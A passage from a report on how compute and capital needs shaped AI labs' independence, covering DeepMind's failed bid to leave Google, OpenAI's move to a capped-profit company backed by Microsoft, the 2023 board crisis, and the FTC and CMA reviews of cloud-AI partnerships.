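The founders also had personal reasons to wait. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had postponed their earn-outs by two years. An earn-out is the point at which a founder can leave with the full payment from a sale. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million but doubted that money would decide the matter for him, since he wanted it mainly to build AGI. On that view, Hassabis stayed at Google because nobody else was offering comparable resources for his research.

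Hassabis never carried out the plan, but it may have helped him. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google, and they could easily have found jobs at Facebook or Apple. If they had left together, Google would have lost the people it had bought the company to get, so it had a reason to keep talking for years. But the threat was not enough to make Google sign, because DeepMind did not have a good enough place to go.

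### Where DeepMind's money came from

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought, gets all its revenue from fees that other Alphabet companies pay for its research. In 2017 it received £54 million in fees and spent £334 million, according to its annual accounts at Companies House, the official company register.

Loans from Google helped fill the gap. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported that DeepMind owed its owner £883 million at the end of 2018, with repayment due the following year. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that Google waived repayment of £1.1 billion in 2019 and agreed to keep funding the lab.

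| Year | Fees from Alphabet companies | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million loss |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit |
| 2021 | £1,365 million | £102 million profit |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £61 million profit |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million profit |

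(Hodson, writing before the 2018 accounts appeared, gives a slightly smaller loss of £282 million for 2017.)

DeepMind moved into profit in 2020 without finding new customers, so the profit did not show that it was becoming self-sufficient. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) also attributes that year's turnover to the group. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that DeepMind gave no specific reason for a threefold jump in revenue, and reported a suggestion of creative accounting.

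DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 offers a more mundane explanation, stating that the company includes a margin when it calculates its fees. If Alphabet pays a subsidiary's costs plus a margin, the subsidiary will make a profit whether or not anyone outside would buy its work. In 2021 the fees exceeded DeepMind's expenses by about 9 per cent. DeepMind later returned some of the money to its parent through a £175 million dividend, according to the same report.

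DeepMind also needed cash for salaries and share awards, which cost much more than its computers. It spent £200 million on staff in 2017, £398 million in 2018 and £473 million in 2019. That was between 60 and 70 per cent of its costs each year, using fees plus losses as a rough measure of total costs for 2018 and 2019. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2020) attributes part of the increase in costs in 2019 to technical infrastructure, so spending on machines was growing too.

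A parent company can set whatever internal price it likes for computing, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google charged DeepMind what a cloud customer would have paid. If it charged less, the accounts understate what an independent DeepMind would have spent on compute.

The filings are clearer about who had legal authority. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman resigned as the company's directors on 24 January 2014, and new directors replaced them the same day, according to DeepMind's accounts for 2013. The three continued to run the lab, but as managers. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) states that the directors delegate operational decisions to management "on a day-to-day basis", and directors can normally take back powers they have delegated.

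By then the company had few employees or inventions of its own. The same report describes its workforce as "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". Its intellectual property had moved to another company in the group on 31 October 2019, during the independence talks. Multinational companies often make such transfers for tax reasons, so this one does not prove that Google was preparing to refuse. But if Google had released DeepMind Technologies Limited after the transfer, the company would have left without the rights to its past work unless the deal returned them.

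### How the talks ended

Hassabis told staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the negotiations were over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had asked for a board on which independent members held the deciding votes.

Google's reasons were largely financial. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised the *Journal*'s report that the options included a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style structure, and that neither made financial sense to Google, which had bought DeepMind outright and was still covering its losses. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* similarly argued that Google could not grant anything like nonprofit status if it wanted value for its money.

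Google's position was reasonable from a shareholder's point of view. It had funded research with no product in sight, and the founders had knowingly sold it the company. Their proposal would have left Google with a large bill and less control just as the research was becoming valuable. A board of eminent outsiders might also have been no more answerable to the public than Google was. The founders replied that this technology was too powerful for any single corporation to control. Their argument did not depend on Google having done anything wrong, which may be why it had so little effect in a commercial negotiation.

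Google also defended the oversight it was offering by pointing out that Suleyman sat on the oversight board, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). He knew the founders' concerns well, but by then he had left DeepMind to become an executive at Google.

DeepMind played down the dispute. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" and continued to have "operational autonomy". The statement fits a search for a new status under the same parent, but it omits the $5 billion plan to leave the group.

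### Why the attempt failed

Google could refuse DeepMind independence because it legally owned the company, and nothing would change until it signed. The conditions of the 2014 sale covered specific matters, such as the use of AGI, but no known clause obliged Google to release the company. Google could have refused even if DeepMind had needed no computers.

DeepMind could not get around Google's refusal by leaving, because it needed money and computing power. As in 2014, money seems to have mattered more than access to hardware, since a lab with enough money could rent machines. Replacing the code and rights that Google owned would have been harder. Compute was a large and growing share of the lab's costs, which only a handful of companies or very rich individuals could cover.

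AI's commercial value gave Google a reason to use its power. Pichai had already objected by 2016, when DeepMind's direct contributions to Google's products were modest. One was software to cool Google's data centres more efficiently, and some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind exaggerated its results. Google was concerned with what AI would become. DeepMind's research successes strengthened the founders' case that no single company should control the technology, but also made Google less willing to give it up.

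The founders were asking Alphabet for billions of dollars and less supervision, and their bargaining position weakened in other ways. Larry Page, whom Hodson described as a sympathiser at the highest level and the nearest thing Hassabis had to a boss, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. Pichai, who had opposed independence three years earlier, replaced him. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, had meanwhile gained a reputation for cutting back Alphabet's loss-making ventures, and AI researchers privately wondered whether DeepMind would be next.

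After six years the founders were also tired of negotiating. Suleyman had gone, and Hassabis had a large laboratory to run. Fatigue probably affected when the talks ended more than how they ended, because another year of meetings would not have given DeepMind a better alternative. As the owner, Google lost very little from delay, because DeepMind kept working for it during the talks.

### What DeepMind gained by staying

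Hassabis lost the legal argument but kept much of the freedom he cared about. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had not interfered much so far, except in the health division. Tim Smith, writing for the technology site Sifted, said DeepMind had operated largely independently until the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, with its parent's money and hardware and the freedom to pursue research with no immediate use.

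DeepMind's greatest success of those years was AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Such predictions matter for understanding diseases and designing drugs. AlphaFold was more accurate than its competitors in December 2018, and a new version in 2020 was far more accurate still. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019, while it was developing AlphaFold, and Google covered the losses without requiring a product in return.

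This is a good argument against leaving Google outright. A new lab with enough money for five years at most, a legal dispute and investors to satisfy would have found it harder to spend years on proteins. It is a weaker argument against the global interest company, since the 2018 term sheet would have given DeepMind's scientists both Google's money and their own board. AlphaFold needed a patient funder with a great deal of money, but it is not clear that the funder had to own the lab.

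Staying also meant that DeepMind's freedom would last only as long as Google found it useful. This may have looked like a small concession in 2021, because Google had mostly left the researchers alone. By August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, engineers were telling Fortune that they feared the barrier between the lab and its parent was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. After the failure of Project Mario, the lab had no independent board that could hold Google to this.

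## How OpenAI's need for compute led it to Microsoft, 2015–2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Its founders, including Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, made it a nonprofit so that no shareholder could control it. By July 2019, OpenAI had set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, which became its only cloud supplier.

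Much of the evidence became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, and the technology site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents, many about Microsoft. Both sides chose what to release. OpenAI published emails in which Musk asked for control, and Musk's lawyers filed documents that made Microsoft look powerful.

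Musk argued that OpenAI, with Microsoft's help, had betrayed the charitable purpose he had paid for. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

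### A nonprofit to counter Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that probably nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology on the world's behalf and pay its researchers as a start-up would. In November he added a commitment to safety in the bylaws, which would require the lab to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

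Musk doubted the structure from the start and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. Donations fell far short of $1 billion, and OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

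At first, OpenAI could buy computing cheaply. Amazon sold it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to GeekWire. When that deal came up for renewal in 2016, Microsoft offered computing worth $60 million at list prices, also for $10 million, over three years. OpenAI would have had to pay the full $10 million even if it used less, and to promote Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to other developers.

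Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. He preferred a donation of spare computing time that either side could end at any time. Altman replied that the team wanted more certainty of access to the machines, but he went back to Microsoft. The company agreed to provide $50 million of computing without requiring the promotion, and to let either side cancel at any time.

OpenAI could give up that certainty because it did not yet need very large clusters. Sutskever had written to Musk in February 2016 that progress depended mainly on ideas from top people, and that clusters were worth having but mattered less.

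### Why donations stopped being enough

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and he explained why in an email. A company with many chips used to be able to run many experiments at once but could not make any single experiment much larger, so a university could compete with Google by running fewer experiments of the same size. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, which let a lab run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He thought the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

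A month later he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab at the time, had about 100,000 GPUs. Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially each year, but believed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

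A charity could have afforded the 2017 request. OpenAI had 55 employees, and in 2016 it had offered researchers between $275,000 and $300,000 a year. At those rates its payroll would have been about $16 million, close to the cost of the new machines. But hardware spending was forecast to grow much faster than staff. Sutskever wanted fewer than four times as many people by 2020, while a hardware budget that started at $12 million and tripled every year would reach nearly $1 billion in four years. Donors might have paid for the researchers but were unlikely to pay for that many computers.

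Cheap computing was also becoming harder to find. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. GeekWire reports that Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, called the cost a "non-starter". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI rented the machines from Google, the company it had set out to counter. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Microsoft had little interest in supplying more discounted machines unless it got something else in return.

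The founders never fully tested how much they could raise from donors. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Even the higher estimate was far below the billions that Sutskever expected to need. The founders also considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about its effects and Musk refused to support it. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he spoke to had an appetite for donating and a "very large" one for investing.

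Staff pay, as well as compute, gave OpenAI a reason to want investors. A for-profit company could give its staff shares, and Brockman wrote that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay. In 2015 one of its founding researchers had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

### The quarrel over control

By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit company. They spent the next two months arguing over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

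Musk's own email describes a slightly different arrangement, in which he would appoint four directors, against three for the other founders, and would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 members, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing members, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept the majority for as long as he wished.

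Sutskever and Brockman raised this danger in a long email on 20 September. They wrote that they had founded OpenAI to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that the proposal would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also questioned why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. Musk broke off the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

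OpenAI badly needed money by then, but it still turned down its richest backer over governance. This suggests that its leaders would not have accepted just any terms in exchange for compute.

Musk next suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The idea came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla. In January 2018 Karpathy wrote to Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, while its parent Alphabet had earned about $20 billion. He did not think OpenAI's way of raising money could ever compete with that. He argued that becoming a for-profit company would attract investment, but OpenAI would then have to build a product, which would distract from research, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He suggested that Tesla could instead serve as OpenAI's "cash cow" once Tesla had sold enough self-driving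 cars.

Musk forwarded the email and called it exactly right. OpenAI says he immediately offered a budget of $1 billion. Its staff did not want to work at Tesla. The plan was also weak because Karpathy was counting on a fully self-driving car within two or three years, and because OpenAI would have had a parent company with duties to its own shareholders, a position DeepMind was then negotiating to escape. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told Brockman and Sutskever that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

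### The capped-profit company

Altman's solution was to sell investors a share of the profits without giving them control. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which took on most of the staff. In announcing it, OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and talented people, and that it had not managed to raise that much as a nonprofit.

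The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email that GeekWire quotes that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and did not seem "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

The rules on control were stricter. The nonprofit's board governed the partnership, and the partnership's first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, an April 2018 statement of principles. Only a minority of directors could own a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to agree in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their money. Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all equity if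 safety required it.

Directors who held no shares had no financial reason to put profit first, but most employees now had one. The board could overrule the employees but needed them to run the lab.

### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested four months later. Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and become "very, very worried", and Nadella decided to back OpenAI despite Bill Gates's doubts. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, help build new supercomputers there, and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. In a compute partnership like this one, a cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy computing power from it.

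Accounts differ on how much of the $1 billion was cash. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019), Altman said it was "cash" and not Azure credits. The Information later examined internal Microsoft data and reported that the deal included "a lot of Azure credits", which let OpenAI train its models almost for free. OpenAI had brought Azure hardly any revenue as a customer, but Azure should have had substantial revenue if OpenAI had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars of Microsoft's cash on its servers. Microsoft may have given credits in addition to the cash, or Altman may have been describing only part of the deal. Neither company appears to have published the split.

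Cash leaves a lab much more independent than credits do, because it can pay for salaries or another company's machines, while Microsoft's credits can be spent only at Microsoft. The contract also made Azure OpenAI's exclusive cloud, so OpenAI could not use even its cash to buy computing from another cloud company.

Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. Microsoft's main formal power was a less visible veto. GeekWire describes an internal OpenAI memo under which "Major Decisions" needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent, so it could block a change in the company's structure, a payment to partners, a merger or a dissolution.

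The veto affected one of OpenAI's safety commitments. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it went further and said it was willing to merge with such a rival, even if its investors got nothing. After July 2019, it needed the consent of Microsoft, an investor with a commercial interest, to merge. OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging.

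### What would happen if OpenAI built AGI

Microsoft also received a licence to OpenAI's technology. In 2019, OpenAI explained that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for compute but would change the lab's focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which it defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, according to VentureBeat.

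In principle, the board could end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. This was a stronger protection than DeepMind had against Google, which owned DeepMind's inventions outright. But the definition of AGI left much room for dispute. According to Willison, a 2023 agreement between the companies set a narrower test, which linked AGI to roughly $100 billion in profit. A board worried about a dangerous but unprofitable system would have struggled to use that test.

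The clause was also limited to intellectual property and did not address computing power. OpenAI would still have needed somewhere to run its AGI, and Azure was its only cloud. If Microsoft had disliked a declaration of AGI, it could have responded by offering less computing power or money. The board never used the clause, which was removed in April 2026 as part of a wider renegotiation.

### The split that produced Anthropic

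At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company. Several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left around the same time, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the study of scaling laws, were among the founders. The group believed strongly that more compute would produce better models, so they were not leaving to escape the need for it.

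The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, though he said people at OpenAI had argued a good deal about how to do it. He said he had not opposed commercial products either, since he had helped to build and sell the language model GPT-3. He described a disagreement about how to develop AI carefully, and about whether he could trust the organisation's leaders to do it.

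By 2024 Amodei ran a company that relied on Amazon and Google, so he had an interest in playing down any objection to cloud investors. But Anthropic's decision to take their money supports his account, because people who had left OpenAI over compute partnerships in general would probably not have signed two themselves. The terms of the Microsoft deal could still have deepened a dispute over safety, since they affected who would get OpenAI's models and whether OpenAI could merge with a safer rival. The available evidence suggests that the deal contributed to the quarrel but was not the main cause.

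### From licensing to products

OpenAI's plan to avoid building a product did not last. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk complained on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. In February 2021, while negotiating for more money, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to GeekWire's documents. The following month the two companies agreed on up to $2 billion in funding, which they did not disclose until 2023.

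In 2022 OpenAI adopted a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then a vice-president, testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important to keep Microsoft investing. According to her notes from the time, he had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that revenue before investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies. Altman knew the next investment depended on revenue, so Microsoft did not have to order OpenAI to become more commercial. This is some of the clearest evidence that the lab's need for compute changed what it did.

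Microsoft was also becoming dependent on OpenAI. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it gave up scarce machines that its own AI teams could have used. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial. In April 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become the next IBM, with OpenAI as the next Microsoft.

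OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two members of the nonprofit's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology. Even so, the two directors, who were supposed to supervise the lab on humanity's behalf, could not question its most important release beforehand.

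ChatGPT made the shortage of machines worse. By late January 2023 OpenAI could serve only six million users a day and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Altman gave this as the reason for hurrying to introduce a paid version, and Nadella agreed that sooner was best. The shortage also made it harder for OpenAI to keep its July 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its compute to safety research.

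Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it came to $10 billion over several years, that Azure would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and that much of the value was in computing power, as with the previous investment. TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud* cites a Semafor report that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the sum in cash. Microsoft had put in or promised $13 billion, nearly a hundred times what donors had given. Because the latest sum was spread over years, OpenAI still had a great deal to lose if the relationship deteriorated.

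### The board dismisses Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. The four directors who made the decision were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company hours later. Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before they told Altman.

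The directors had clear authority to do this. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and one of its executives later testified that it had "zero voting rights". Microsoft could veto mergers and changes in structure, but not the choice of chief executive.

Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers resigned that evening, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of staff had told Altman and Brockman they would follow. By Saturday night Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary. On Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of his team, and the company soon extended the offer to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned.

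On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not get a seat at first and accepted an investigation into his dismissal, so the old directors did not lose everything. But they had used their most important power, dismissing the chief executive, and had to reverse the decision within five days.

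### How much did Microsoft's computers matter?

The employee revolt started before Microsoft offered anyone a job, so Microsoft's computers cannot have caused it. Many employees were loyal to Altman and Brockman, and some of the most senior had already resigned.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, which would have matched employees' pay and replaced their unvested equity. Microsoft would not have needed to consider paying so much if employees had wanted only computing power.

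The board made matters worse by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and he described the episode as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. The launch of ChatGPT suggests that the directors had a serious complaint, but employees had to choose between a popular leader and an accusation without details. A fuller explanation might have kept some of them, or at least given the board more time, but it was less likely to persuade those who stood to lose a lot of money.

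Microsoft gave OpenAI's staff a way to leave together and carry on with the same work. An ordinary start-up could have offered jobs to a few dozen researchers, but it could not have taken in a whole frontier lab. Unlike DeepMind's researchers a few years earlier, OpenAI's employees could move to a company that already ran their models on its own machines and held a licence to the technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, the compute and the rights to continue.

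Google or Amazon could also have paid OpenAI's staff and given them plenty of computers, and Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to Microsoft's competitors. Without Microsoft's offer, the employees might have scattered among several companies, leaving the board with a legal entity, its models and hardly anyone to work on them. The directors would have been under enormous pressure even then. But Microsoft's offer meant the staff had much less to lose by resigning together, which made their threat easier to believe.

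There is less evidence that Microsoft directly used its position as a supplier. GeekWire's account of the messages between Nadella, his executives and Altman includes no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. Musk's lawyers selected many of those documents and would have had good reason to include one. Nadella also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, according to Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. Even without a threat, the directors could see that OpenAI relied on Microsoft for all its cloud computing and for future instalments of a $10 billion investment, and that Microsoft had publicly sided with Altman after they dismissed him.

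Microsoft's influence is easiest to see in the choice of new directors for OpenAI's nonprofit, where it had no vote but helped decide who was appointed. Altman asked Nadella and his colleagues about candidates, and Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". Evidence at the trial showed that Nadella had opposed Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former member of Amazon's board. His stated concern was their ties to competitors rather than safety, and he said OpenAI could have ignored him. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later did.

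Nadella still wanted something more formal. "Surprises are bad," he said during the crisis (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He insisted that OpenAI's governance would have to change, and Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat on the new board.

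## What cloud companies get from investing in AI labs, 2021–2025

Amazon and Google followed Microsoft in partnering with AI labs, and both chose Anthropic, which owned no data centres. Google signed its first agreement for special rights over Anthropic in October 2022, and Amazon became an investor in September 2023. By the end of 2024, the three cloud companies had reportedly invested about $24 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic.

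The partners announced only some of the terms of their deals. Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from two competition authorities that can demand internal documents, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Both removed confidential details before publishing, so the evidence has gaps, some of them on key points.

### How a compute partnership works

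The cloud company buys shares in the lab, or convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares. The lab signs a contract to buy computing power from the investor, often for about as much money as it is receiving, and trains and runs its models on the investor's machines. The cloud company also sells its business customers access to those models, and the partners usually share some of the revenue.

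Amazon's first deal with Anthropic had most of these parts. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 for notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS) its primary cloud provider. It agreed to build, train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and to help develop later versions of them. It also agreed to keep offering its Claude models on Bedrock, where AWS customers can use models from several developers, and let Amazon build Claude into its own services.

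The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites press reports that Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, which equalled Amazon's whole investment at the time. Google had reportedly invested $550 million by October 2023, when it agreed to put in up to $2 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, which was more than Google's existing and promised investments combined. Google also sold Claude through Vertex AI, its equivalent of Bedrock, and supplied Anthropic with both its own TPU chips and Nvidia's chips. In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion, and AWS also became Anthropic's "primary training partner".

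The FTC's staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a lab spends an investor's money on that investor's cloud services. For example, a cloud company might invest $4 billion in a lab that spends all of it on the company's servers. If the servers cost the company 60 cents for every dollar it charges (an assumption for illustration), it gets $4 billion worth of shares for a net $2.4 billion. It also records $4 billion in cloud sales. This calculation overstates the benefit if the company could have rented the same servers to other customers, as it probably could have in 2023, when AI chips were scarce.

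The FTC found documents suggesting that several cloud companies saw their investments in AI labs and their cloud contracts with them as linked, although one cloud company said publicly that different teams had negotiated the two. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. Another noted that it risked little, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

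The shares turned out to be worth far more than the cloud contracts of those years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion in an April 2026 filing, roughly nine times the $8 billion it had invested by the end of 2024. Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic, and its contract capped the stake at 15 per cent.

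### What the FTC found

The FTC examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to provide their agreements, their reasons for signing them, internal analyses of competition, and documents about their influence over each other. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025.

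The FTC staff did not judge whether the deals were illegal or had harmed competition. They anonymized much of the evidence to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell whether a finding about "at least one" partnership refers to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain because the FTC had carried out the study under the previous administration.

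The staff found that the cloud companies held significant equity stakes or rights to profits. The documents also confirmed that more than one partnership included a revenue share. Press reports had suggested that the share could extend to a lab's direct sales of access to its models, so a cloud company could gain even when a customer bypassed it. Some companies recognised that the cloud partner might one day buy the lab outright, although others were less keen on the idea.

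Exclusivity varied. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for most of the period, while Anthropic could use both Amazon and Google. But several partnerships limited a lab's freedom to give other cloud companies the same benefits. At least one contract effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the partner's cloud had it. The contract also barred the lab from keeping a substantially better model for itself to attract customers.

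A lab bound by such a parity clause can still withhold a model from everyone, for example if it thinks the model is dangerous. But the clause could hinder a cautious release, such as selling the model only through the lab's own service at first and watching how people use it.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one required the lab to give advance notice of important decisions. The FTC's staff noted that the companies used these rights to different degrees.

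The cloud companies also learned a great deal about the labs' work. More than one partnership gave the investor access to core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. In at least one, employees of one partner worked inside the other, and a company described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company looked at its partner's weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what AI developers would need from the cloud company's data centres.

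All three investors were building their own models, so this information could help them compete with their partners. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train on them.

In return, the labs got money, engineering help and access to large companies that already bought cloud services. Some also received discounts much larger than those cloud companies advertise, although the staff could not compare them with other privately negotiated prices. Even so, the staff doubted that a lab could have obtained the compute and capital without accepting the other terms.

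### When does a stake amount to control?

The CMA considered the investments under British merger law, which applies when one company gains influence over another, even without buying it. The lowest level is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is "de facto control", the ability to decide that policy without owning a majority of the votes, and the highest is full legal control. In 2024 the CMA could review a deal only if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million or the companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. It also had to act within four months of the deal or of the important facts becoming known.

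It looked at five deals between large cloud companies and AI developers.

| Deal | Decision | Finding on influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft took over almost the whole team | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The CMA did not decide | UK business too small to review |
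| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not control | No new merger to review |

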